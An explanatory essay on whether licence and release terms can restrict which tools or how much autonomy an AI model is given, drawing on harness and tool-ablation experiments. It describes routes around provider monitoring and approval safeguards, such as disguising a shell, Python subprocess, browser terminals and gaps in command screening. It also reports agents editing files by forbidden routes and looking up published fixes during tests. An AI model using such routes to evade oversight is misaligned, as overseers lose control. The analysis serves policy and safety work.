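# Licence and release terms that restrict which tools an AI model may be connected to

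## How a model is connected to tools, and what a release term could say about it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, visit a website or move a robot arm on its own. People give it such abilities by adding software that passes some of its output to a tool. A tool is anything outside the model that the model's output can operate, such as a browser, a database or a machine. The added software is called a harness, though many papers call it a scaffold. An agent is a model running in a harness that lets it take several actions in a row towards a goal.

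Release terms, the conditions developers attach to the models they release, mostly restrict the purposes a model may be used for. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes typical bans on uses ranging from building competing models to spreading disinformation. A release term could also forbid users to connect a model to certain tools or to let it act unsupervised. Such a term has some appeal, because the same model can do far more in a good harness than in a bare chat window. Whether it could work depends first on where the connection between model and tool is made.

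### The agent loop

The most general tool anyone can give an agent is a shell, a program that runs typed commands on a computer. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a page of documentation from the company that develops the Claude models, works through a small example with a common shell called bash:

1. The harness sends the model a user's request, "List all Python files in the current directory", along with a notice that a bash tool is available.
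2. The model produces a sentence of ordinary text and a structured block that names the tool and a command, `ls *.py`, which lists every file whose name ends in ".py".
3. The harness picks the command out of that text, runs it in a shell on the user's machine and collects the output, in this case two file names.
4. The harness sends the whole conversation back to the model with the output added. The model then either answers in words or produces another command, and the cycle repeats.

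Only step 3 affects the computer, and the model has no part in it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for the GPT models and adds that OpenAI inserts the tool descriptions into the model's prompt. To the model, then, a tool is a passage of text. Developers also train models on particular tool formats, and Anthropic reports that Claude calls those tools more reliably, but an agent can work without them. *mini-SWE-agent*, a small coding agent whose only tool is bash, does not use the tool-calling interface, so its makers can say that it runs with "literally any model".

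A release term about tools is a rule about software that somebody else writes and runs, because the model itself has no setting that a developer could use to block access to a shell. Anthropic's minimal example of such software is a few dozen lines long. Tools that the provider operates itself are an exception. Anthropic, for instance, runs web search and a code sandbox on its own servers and could withdraw either. But Anthropic says the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that customers define and run.

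### What the provider can see and switch off

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of release options, from models that no outsider can use, through access by app or by API (the interface through which a customer's software sends requests), to weights (the model's trained parameters) that anyone may download. For a rule about tools, the distinction that matters is between a hosted model, which stays on the provider's servers, and an open-weight model, which users can download and run on their own machines.

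A host keeps a good deal of control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds identity checks on customers. The host normally receives the list of tools with a customer's request, then each call the model makes and each result returned, so it could refuse any request that declares a bash tool.

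The host can see only what passes through the API, however. Anthropic receives a customer's description of a tool and the results the tool returns, but never the code behind it, so a customer could describe a shell as something more innocent. A harness built like mini-SWE-agent would declare no tool at all, although the host could still read the commands and their output in the conversation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how much a host must guess even when it studies its traffic closely. Its researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls from the public API. They could not reliably link separate requests into one session, tell whether the financial trades in the data were real, or see any human review further downstream. Claude, judging from context, found signs of human involvement in 73% of calls. Manual checks showed that it sometimes saw a person where there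 was none, so the true share is probably lower.

With open weights the developer loses even this partial view. Once someone has downloaded the model, the developer can no longer use any of the controls in the *MAIAM* list on that copy, and the same paper counts "embed it in an autonomous agent with tool access" among the things another party can do without the developer's knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside evaluators found it excessively flattering, but could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A developer can ship safety filters with the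 weights, but users can trivially disable them, as they could a harness with a built-in approval step.

### Licence, terms of service, usage policy, contract

Open-weight models are usually released under a licence, which gives permission to copy, run and modify the weights. Some licences, such as the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), forbid listed uses and pass the bans on to later users. According to Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), these are copyright licences, and it is unclear whether copyright protects a model.

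Terms of service are the contract a user accepts to use a hosted model. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) take effect when a person uses the service, without a signature or negotiation.

A usage policy lists the uses a provider forbids or allows only under conditions, and it binds customers through the contract that incorporates it. One of Anthropic's published customer agreements incorporates its policy this way and also requires the customer to answer reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify how it uses the service. For a clause restricting tools, the duty to answer these requests could matter more than the duty to follow the policy, because it extends to what the customer does outside the API.

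A negotiated contract sets terms for one customer. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic may agree contracts with certain government customers that tailor the policy's restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authorities. Providers also run access programmes, in which they vet applicants before letting them use a model.

These instruments had rarely been tested in court when Henderson and Lemley wrote. They found some account suspensions, but no developer that had tried to enforce such terms through monetary penalties or an injunction.

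### Levels of autonomy

A release term might limit how freely an agent acts as well as which tools it has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a choice the developer makes, separate from how capable the agent is. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has fewer powers and more autonomy than one that has a browser and a shell but stops to ask before every step.

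Their scale has five levels, each named after the role left to the user. They illustrate all five with the same agent, the same tools and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and does the research while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request or completes a line of code. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it, keeps some of the tasks and can take over the agent's work at any moment. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks which areas of the literature deserve a closer look, and the user can comment or pause it but may have no way to take control. At level 4 the user is an approver, who says in advance which actions need permission, such as logging in to a website, and otherwise hears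 from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off. At level 5 the user is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off-switch, and the agent delivers a finished report.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's internal agents by risk, adopts the scale in full. But level names don't mean the same thing on every scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several scales, includes one that puts "consultant" at level 2 and "collaborator" at level 3 and uses both words for the AI's role. A release term that capped an agent at "collaborator" would therefore have to specify the scale.

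Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, digital documents stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The agent's developer would submit a working copy to an outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, together with an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. The researchers suggest testing agents through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches the required success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more substantial help until the agent succeeds, and the amount of help it needed determines its level.

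A model developer could write a term that allowed tool connections only inside certified agents. But a certificate describes a finished agent, and changing the agent's tools or environment invalidates it. The paper gives the example of adding a tool that can manipulate a database. A person who downloads a model and adds tools as the work requires would need a new certificate each time. According to the paper, the levels also have a weakness, because a level 4 agent carries similar risks to a level 5 agent when a single click of approval is all that keeps it from doing what the level 5 agent does.

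### A sample clause and five tests

An invented clause makes the question concrete:

> No one may connect the model to software that runs shell commands with internet access unless a person approves each command.

The first half limits tools and the second half limits autonomy. It does not match any one of the five levels, since the agent may do all the planning, as at level 4, and yet must ask permission at every step. A clause like this has to pass five tests:

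1. Definition: can the drafter say which set-ups it covers, so that a provider and a user would agree on a given case?
2. Binding force: does it bind the person who makes the connection?
3. Detection: can anyone see that a user has broken it?
4. Stopping: can anyone put an end to the breach?
5. Effect: does it change what the model can do?

The other four presuppose the first, and the sample clause already has trouble there.

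### Four borderline set-ups

Suppose a user gives the model no shell, only an interpreter for the programming language Python, to analyse some data. Python's *subprocess* module starts other programs, and with one option set it hands a command to the shell, so one line of Python can run the shell commands the clause was meant to prevent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of the active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a standing approval rule for bash. Only 5% allowed every shell command outright, but another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic calls "essentially equivalent in practice". Adding "or any program that can start a shell" to the clause would not quite fix it, because Python can delete files and fetch web pages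 without a shell. The clause would have to refer instead to software that runs code the model wrote, which would include a great many harmless data-analysis tools.

A browser can give an agent access to a shell even when the harness contains none. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers its customers CloudShell, a "browser-based, pre-authenticated shell" that opens from a web page. If the user has already logged in, an agent whose only tool is a browser could open that page and type commands that run on Amazon's machines. To cover this case, the clause would need the words "local or remote". It would also need to specify whether it restricts the connection or the running of commands. If it restricts connections that could lead to a shell, it covers every browser agent on the open web, because any of them might reach such a page. If it restricts running commands, it leaves ordinary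 browsing alone, but compliance can be judged only from a record of what the agent did, not from the set-up in advance.

The second half of the clause fails more awkwardly, because a person who approves every command without reading it complies in full. This is close to normal behaviour. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue, and the company's later figures show that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are surely for safe commands, so the figure proves little by itself. An experiment provides better evidence. An outside vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, swapped one prompt for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had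 little to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify a change in its own product, but neither point accounts for a failure this large. A cap on prompts per session might help somewhat, but even early in a session testers approved more than four in five of the dangerous commands. A drafter could write "reads and approves", but no log can confirm that a person read the command.

The experiment also bears on the word "person". In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated classifier, instead of the user, the default approver of Claude Code's actions on most individual and team plans. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Under the sample clause, that default would be a breach whenever the machine has internet access, while human approval, which let through far more of the commands, would be allowed. Earlier in the year Anthropic had argued against requiring people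 to approve every action, because doing so causes friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It preferred to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Its evidence was that experienced users approve automatically in over 40% of sessions, against roughly 20% for newer users, yet also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%. Interruptions show that somebody is watching, but not that they catch the harmful actions. A contract term requiring only that people be "able to intervene" would be looser still, because a level 5 agent with an off-switch might satisfy it.

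The wording "each command" is also too loose, because a person can see a command without seeing all the code it runs. In another of Anthropic's examples, the model installs a software library, writes a short script into a file and then runs the file with `python fetch_joke.py`. That last command doesn't show what the script does. A single line can also chain several commands together. Anthropic's sample code for screening commands looks for the symbols that chain them, but misses those symbols when there is no space around them. The company describes the check as a tripwire for obvious mistakes and recommends isolating the whole session in a container or virtual machine. The clause would have to require that the person sees the full code, including any script that a command calls.

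Finally, take a person who asks a chatbot for commands, pastes them into a terminal and pastes the output back. The loop is the same as before, except that a person replaces the harness. No software connects the model to the shell, so the clause does not apply. Anthropic's product includes this route, since the user can still run the command personally when the classifier refuses outright to send data to an outside destination. A clause that covered pasting would forbid what programmers do every day with any chatbot. It seems better to leave pasting out and to say that the clause concerns software that passes code written by the model to a machine. A small program that did the pasting automatically would then fall under the clause.

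With these repairs the clause reads roughly as follows:

> No one may use software that sends code written by the model to be run on a local or remote machine with internet access, unless a person first sees and approves the full code, including any script it calls.

This covers the Python interpreter and the web terminal, and leaves out a person who pastes in the model's output. It still doesn't distinguish a tool that only reads from one that clicks. It also raises new questions, such as whether a database query counts as code, and covers far more everyday software than the original did. Anthropic's existing rules on human oversight avoid most of these problems because they go by purpose. They require a human in the loop for consumer-facing legal, financial and employment uses, whatever the tools. Such a rule is easier to define, but it doesn't cover a coding agent with an open shell.

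## Experiments that change only the harness

A licence clause that bars connecting a model to a shell is useful only if the model can do less without one. Researchers have come close to measuring this by holding a model fixed and changing the software around it, called the harness. Most did so for a different reason, to find out how much of a benchmark score (the share of a fixed set of test tasks that a system completes) depends on the model and how much on the harness. Some found no detectable difference between harnesses, while others found gaps of more than 40 percentage points. Results from the few experiments that removed tools altogether vary just as widely.

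### What a finished model can still gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gathered published results on what they call post-training enhancements, techniques that improve a model after its developer has finished the main training run. They sort them into five kinds:

- Tool enhancements teach a model to use something like a web browser.
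- Prompting enhancements change the text the model receives, for instance by adding solved examples.
- Scaffolding enhancements are programs that structure the model's work, including those that turn it into an agent.
- Solution-choice enhancements generate many answers and pick one.
- Data enhancements produce better material for fine-tuning, a short extra round of training.

A clause about tools would restrict the tool enhancements and some of the scaffolding. It would leave the rest alone.

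Five points on one benchmark can represent more progress than five points on another, so the researchers convert every improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with computation C, and an enhancement then raises its score. If reaching that higher score by training alone would have taken computation C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Their first worked example is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. Training it took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, compared with about 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no tools. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so on those benchmarks its tools helped more than a roughly 20-fold increase in training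 computation. The fine-tuning took roughly 0.1% as much computation as the original training. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, although it had a translator, so the equivalent multiple of training computation there was about 1.

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5 and some were above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. One harness, LATS, let GPT-3.5 test its own code and search among alternatives. With it, GPT-3.5 outperformed the larger GPT-4, which used ordinary prompting, on a programming benchmark. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much computation to train. LATS needed about 80 times as much computation per answer, which is a significant expense for a company serving millions of users but a small one for someone who wants a single result.

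These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the papers they drew on may have chosen benchmarks that favoured their methods. A gain can also look enormous because extra training hardly helps on that benchmark. The measure has a further problem for a tool clause, because it cannot be calculated where tools matter most. One system in the survey used GPT-4 to plan chemical syntheses and send instructions to a liquid-handling robot. No amount of extra training would let a model without tools move liquid, so C′ does not exist. For tasks like this, a limit on tools does limit what the model can do, unless a person carries out the steps by hand.

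### One model in several harnesses

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses on the same five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The simplest harness, ReAct, is a plain agent loop. Another gives the model three roles in turn (planner, actor and rater), and the third makes it write a complete plan before using any tool. Starace published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data. GAIA is a set of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The models tried 139 of these questions, three times each in every harness, and completed 5,907 runs.

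On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% correctly in the plain loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a difference of 28 points. These figures exclude runs that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's API. If those runs count as wrong answers, the difference is 14 points. On the same questions, GPT-5.5's score changed by only 6 points between the two setups, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 17.

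Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. The three Anthropic models followed that pattern on the easier questions, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, the smallest, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. A developer therefore can't assume that the next model will depend less on its harness.

The plain loop had a full web browser and no text editor, while the other two harnesses shared a search tool and an editor. Starace acknowledges that any comparison with the plain loop therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. In the statistical model, the two harnesses with identical tools gave Opus almost the same advantage over the plain loop, so some of the 28 points, perhaps most, may come from the change of tools.

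Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller differences in pass rates. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source coding harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's pass rate differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and even the largest gap was at the edge of what chance could produce. Token use varied far more. Qwen used about 28,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure and bill text) per solved task in the harness Goose and about 1.15 million in OpenCode, some 40 times as many. The two harnesses took similar numbers of turns, so the difference comes mostly from how much text each one sends per turn. Part of it may also come from Goose reporting its tokens differently.

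*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), the most careful of these comparisons, tested whether changing the harness alters results more than rerunning the same harness. Seven models repaired real software faults from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks, a plain rerun changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, as did changing the harness, while changing the model changed 26%. No harness led across the seven models. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points averaged over four models, although mini-SWE-agent has only a bash tool and Claude Code adds separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. Costs differed by a factor of four at most, and often by less than 10%, so a fortyfold gap is not typical.

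METR, an organisation that tests how much AI models can do on their own, reached a similar result with a different measure. Its "time horizon" is roughly the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that a model completes half the time. METR compared its own general-purpose harnesses with the products Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. When it resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's plain loop in 50.7% of samples, and GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's harness in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. METR notes that people mostly use both products interactively, while its tests run the agent without human input.

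*How good is your harness?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, statistically separates the effects of the harness and the model on the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. It reports that choosing the best harness gains about as much as choosing the best model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey that examines submissions to the same leaderboard, also finds large gaps between harnesses but concludes that an agent still needs a model that can plan, program and debug.

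Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publishes the accuracy and cost of 18 models, many of them tested in more than one harness. After allowing for price and the difficulty of each benchmark, they found that the harness explained more of the remaining variation in scores than the model did. In the most extreme cases, changing the harness gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They compare this with the price of a given level of AI performance, which normally falls about tenfold a year, so such a change would be equivalent to about two years of progress.

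### Why the results disagree

The difference in scores between two harnesses depends heavily on how good the worse one is. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of software repairs with a harness built for that kind of work and 34% with the leaderboard's general-purpose one. For the small model o4-mini, the gap was nearly 48 points. Liu and Han compared three mature products and found little difference between them. They also mention a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A large gap may therefore reflect only a poor connection between one of the harnesses and the benchmark.

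A harness can also suit one model and hamper another. In Liu and Han's tests, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. As far as they could tell, OpenCode did worse with Qwen because it cut off very long responses and did not ask the model to continue. It ended 34 attempts that way, and 33 of them failed. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which used 274 general tasks, nine models' scores varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points across harnesses, and one Qwen model's varied by 39.2. Small models seem especially sensitive to the choice of harness. In *Blind Spots* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B scored 43.1 in a harness designed for small models and 25.0 in OpenHands, a general one.

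Small samples make results noisier. In Vats and Golev's study of 50 tasks, each task is worth two points. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. They also ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice on the 445 tasks. The three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run but 3.4 points apart in the second, which would have looked like a real difference if it had been the only run. A harness also can't add much when a model already succeeds nearly every time. Claude Opus 5.5 passed between 93% and 95% of the tasks that all three harnesses completed.

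These studies most likely show that two competent harnesses with similar tools give similar results. A licence term that only moved users from one such harness to another would therefore raise some users' costs but have little other effect. However, the studies almost always compare one tool-equipped harness with another, whereas a licence restriction would take a tool away. Gundlach and colleagues point out that their harnesses would have looked "comparatively amazing" against a baseline without tool calls.

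### Harnesses that do the model's work

Some of the largest gains come from a harness that needs no shell or internet connection. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks were questions about what a character in a story or a household scene believes or wants. Each strong model was given 5% of the questions with their answers and could revise its harness any number of times. A person then ran the finished harness on a full test set of 3,900 questions. The best harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91 without changing its weights.

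The gains came mainly from code that sorted the questions by type, solved parts of them by fixed rules and forced answers into the right format, and little from longer reasoning by the small model. On one of the four benchmarks, the harness-writers found they could reduce the questions entirely to rules, so the improvement there is little evidence of how well the small model understands other minds. The researchers judge that on the other three, the harness made the model's task easier without bypassing it.

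In extreme cases, a harness can leave the model with almost nothing to do. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) audited a data-collection benchmark whose harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result by itself. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring also checked only the form of the answer and ignored its content. After the researchers corrected the scoring and returned the decisions to the models, accuracy ranged from 0.974 for the best model to zero for the two weakest.

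The sample clause would not cover these changes to the harness. Its repaired form covers only code "written by the model" and run on a machine with internet access. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, another model wrote the code in advance, and the fixed rules do not require a network. A clause broad enough to cover such a harness would have to regulate any program that processes a model's questions or answers, which includes most software built on a language model.

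### Taking tools away

The largest effect of removing tools appears in mathematics. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave models theorems from advanced textbooks and courses, each with an ordinary written proof, and asked for a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. On 230 tasks with a single gap to fill, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 70.9% with its tools and 2.6% without them. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 64.3% to 1.3%.

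That comparison slightly overstates the effect of the tools, because the models without tools also had to answer in one attempt. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment on 72 problems in which they kept the agent loop and the budget of $200 per problem but selectively removed tools. The models could test Lean code by running fragments in an interactive checker or by building the whole project. They also had a search engine for Lean's library of existing mathematics.

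| Tools available | Gemini 3.7 Flash, solved of 72 | GPT-5.6 Sol, solved of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| All tools (three runs) | 36 to 38 | 43 to 44 |
| No interactive checker | 36 | 45 |
| No library search | 35 | 44 |
| No project build | 24 | 39 |
| Neither checker nor build | 1 | 4 |
| Files only | 1 | 1 |

Each way of checking a proof can largely stand in for the other, so removing one reduces the models' ability to produce proofs only slightly or moderately, while removing both destroys it. This is a reason for drafters not to name products or particular tools. A clause that banned the interactive checker would have had no measurable effect, while one that banned every tool for running what the model writes would have stopped nearly all the proofs. The sample clause takes the broader approach, but applies only to machines with internet access. Arnal and colleagues ran all their tools with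 the network switched off, so the clause would not have prevented any of either model's proofs.

Liu and Han got the opposite result in one experiment. They removed the shell from Claude Code, so the model could still edit files but could not run tests, and had Claude Opus 5 attempt the 45 hardest software repairs. It passed 34, compared with 35 or 36 in three ordinary runs. Its results on individual tasks matched those of the ordinary runs about as closely as those runs matched each other. It also produced roughly twice as much written reasoning, which suggests that it reasoned through what it would otherwise have tried in the shell.

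This was one run of one model, so it can't settle much alone, but the contrast with the Lean result makes sense. A programmer who knows a project can often see a fault by reading the code, and a repair counts as correct if it passes the tests, however it is written. A long Lean proof fails on one wrong step, and the model has to learn where that step is. Restricting tools within the same broad class also did little in other work on coding agents. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) limited Claude Code and Codex to a shell or to a single tool for running code. According to Liu and Han's summary, pass rates stayed level and only the cost changed. For Codex the restriction was only an instruction in the prompt. In 110 logged runs the agent changed files by the forbidden route 7 times under one restriction and 4 times under the other, compared with 344 times without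 any. Such an instruction evidently works on a cooperative model, but any user can delete it.

Network access mattered more than the shell did because it let agents look up the answer. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed internet access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published repair in 312 of 439 attempts. Of the attempts in which they found it, 96% passed, against 71% of those that never used the network. The two groups of attempts may also have differed in other ways, so the 25-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the network alone. The Claude models looked up the repair in only 4 of 445 attempts. Liu and Han rightly discarded these results, because looking up the answer defeats the purpose of a test. But someone who wants a working program or exploit won't mind where the agent found it. The part of the sample clause that mentions the internet may therefore restrict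 more than the part that mentions commands.

The results for tasks with images are mixed. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) examined two agents that can manipulate a picture while they reason about it. At least one set-up without tools also solved 93.2% of the problems that one agent solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that the other did. This comparison favours the tool-free set-ups, which had several chances at each problem, but it suggests that many tool calls only confirm what the model could already tell. On the harder tasks of *AgentVista* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both did best with the full set of tools, which included web search as well as image manipulation. Unlike cropping a picture, a search can give the model information it did not already have.

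*What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) offers a way to understand these differences. Removing a tool takes away both the operation it performs and the information it shows the model. The paper studies an agent that answers business questions from a database, using a tool that compiles queries and also reveals how the tables are laid out. The researchers replaced this tool with a lookup that shows the layout but doesn't compile queries. Banning a shell likewise stops commands from running and cuts off the error messages and file listings they return, unless another tool supplies them. Claude Opus 5 could still read the files it needed, but the Lean agents had no other way to learn that a proof had failed.

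A limit on tools reduces capability when it removes every source of some information the task requires, or when the task consists of acting on the world. The experiments give only an upper bound on the capability lost under the sample clause, because the clause allows commands that a person approves. A user who approves every command keeps all of the model's ability, but the work takes longer.

### Testing in one harness and releasing for any

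Developers usually have to decide whether a model is safe to release from tests in a few harnesses. The score from such a test is a lower bound on what users will get from the model, and running more tasks in the same harness tightens that bound only to a limited extent. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated how well the rankings from 22 benchmarks would hold up under new conditions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model together with its harness, scored 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of models alone scored 0.15 to 0.84. Adding unlimited similar tasks would have raised the scores for models alone by at most about 0.10, because the uncertainty came from having tried too few harnesses. A release decision depends on whether a model crosses some threshold of danger rather than on its rank, but the remedy, testing in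 more harnesses, is the same. Gundlach and colleagues advise anyone who wants to know a model's maximum ability to run it in several harnesses and take the best result.

Better harnesses will also appear after release. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes an automated search that repeatedly rewrites a harness using the scores of earlier versions. For Claude Opus 4.6, it found a harness that passed 76.4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, compared with 74.7% for one that engineers had tuned by hand. That gain was small, but the gains were far larger in Qian and colleagues' experiment, where a stronger model wrote the harness. The weaker of their two target models gained the most. Someone who downloads an open-weight model today could use next year's models to build a harness for it, and the developer would have no chance to test the combination first.

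Davidson and colleagues proposed that developers handle this problem with a "safety buffer", putting protective measures in place at a level of capability somewhat below the one they consider dangerous. They did not say how wide the buffer should be. The later experiments suggest that a few points may be enough to cover the difference between competent harnesses on software tasks, if the developer's own harness was competent. Starace's results indicate that the buffer should be wider for hard questions of other kinds. No sensible buffer would cover a test that left out a whole class of tools. For example, a developer that ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the Lean tasks without tools would have recorded 2.6%, although the model could score 70.9% with them.

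How well a model behaves can also depend on the harness. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 cases involving a bank's rules of conduct. Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% correctly in a harness with a reviewing step and 82.1% in one where it had to search for the policy itself, while deepseek-v4.1-flash showed no detectable difference. A developer that checks a model's conduct in its own product therefore learns more about how the model behaves there than about how it would behave in someone else's harness.

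A tool clause could confine users to the kind of set-up the developer has tested, but only if they comply. If the developer skipped the forbidden tools in its tests because the licence forbids them, it would know least about how the model behaves when used by people who ignore the licence. It should test with a shell and an open network whatever the terms say, and judge the release on that result unless it has some means of making users comply.

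## Use restrictions in open-weight licences

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot see what users connect to it, so the licence is the obvious place to limit tools. Tens of thousands of published models already carry licences that forbid certain uses. Nearly all of these bans concern purposes and harms, such as harassment or fraud, though a few come close to restricting machines or unsupervised action. The bans on purposes and harms are difficult to enforce, and a restriction on tools probably would be too.

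### From withheld models to RAIL licences

The RAIL initiative began in 2019 to promote licences that restrict what people do with AI systems. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) made the early case for such licences. Some developers who worried about misuse had held their work back. OpenAI, for instance, first released only a much smaller version of its language model GPT-2, and later offered GPT-3 only through an API. A licence with use restrictions would let developers share a model widely and still forbid the uses they feared.

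Contractor and colleagues showed two ways of writing such restrictions. One was to turn a statement from an existing ethics guideline into a promise by the user. The other was to start from a model's known weaknesses. An object detector published by IBM performed badly in poor light, so they suggested that its licence could restrict use in autonomous agents and prohibit use on security footage. The clause they drafted covered law enforcement, security and surveillance but not autonomous agents. They did limit autonomy in their clause for a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative, which required the user to add "human intermediaries" when applying it to informal speech or unfiltered social media. A developer could use the same method to restrict tools. If tests showed that a model often deleted the wrong files, its licence could forbid connecting it to a shell.

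In 2022 the research collaboration BigScience extended the approach to large language models with BLOOM, a multilingual model. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, BigScience banned uses for which the model was technically unsuited or which raised ethical or legal concerns. That August, BigScience (2022) adapted the BLOOM licence into OpenRAIL-M, a general licence that any developer can attach to a model. "Open" means the model is free of charge and users may relicense it, and "M" means the restrictions apply to the model but not to the source code around it.

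### How OpenRAIL-M works

The licence lets anyone copy, modify, host and distribute the model, free of charge and without a time limit. An attachment lists thirteen kinds of forbidden use, including breaking the law, harming minors, spreading false information to hurt others, harassing people, impersonating people without their consent, giving medical advice and predicting whether a person will commit a crime.

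The third element is a duty to pass the list on. A company that fine-tunes an OpenRAIL-M model and sells access to the result through an API must write the thirteen bans into its customers' contracts as an "enforceable provision", give notice of them, and require its users to comply. A customer who is allowed to redistribute the model has the same duty. The company may add its own terms but may not drop any of the bans. The duty still applies if the company trains a new model to imitate the old one's output, because the licence counts the new model as a derivative.

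If a developer added the sample clause as a fourteenth item, this duty would, at least formally, extend the clause to every fine-tuned version and hosting service. The clause would bind anyone who runs the model in a harness, because the licence defines "You" to include anyone who makes use of the model. But it would not bind a programmer who publishes a harness without a model, since publishing one requires no licence to the weights.

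It is less clear who could act on a breach. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which BigScience publishes a model, another company improves it, and a stranger uses the improved version to harass someone online. The licence doesn't settle whether the victim or BigScience may sue the stranger, or whether BigScience may sue the company that improved the model for failing to enforce the terms. The chain of parties could easily be longer with an agent that uses a shell.

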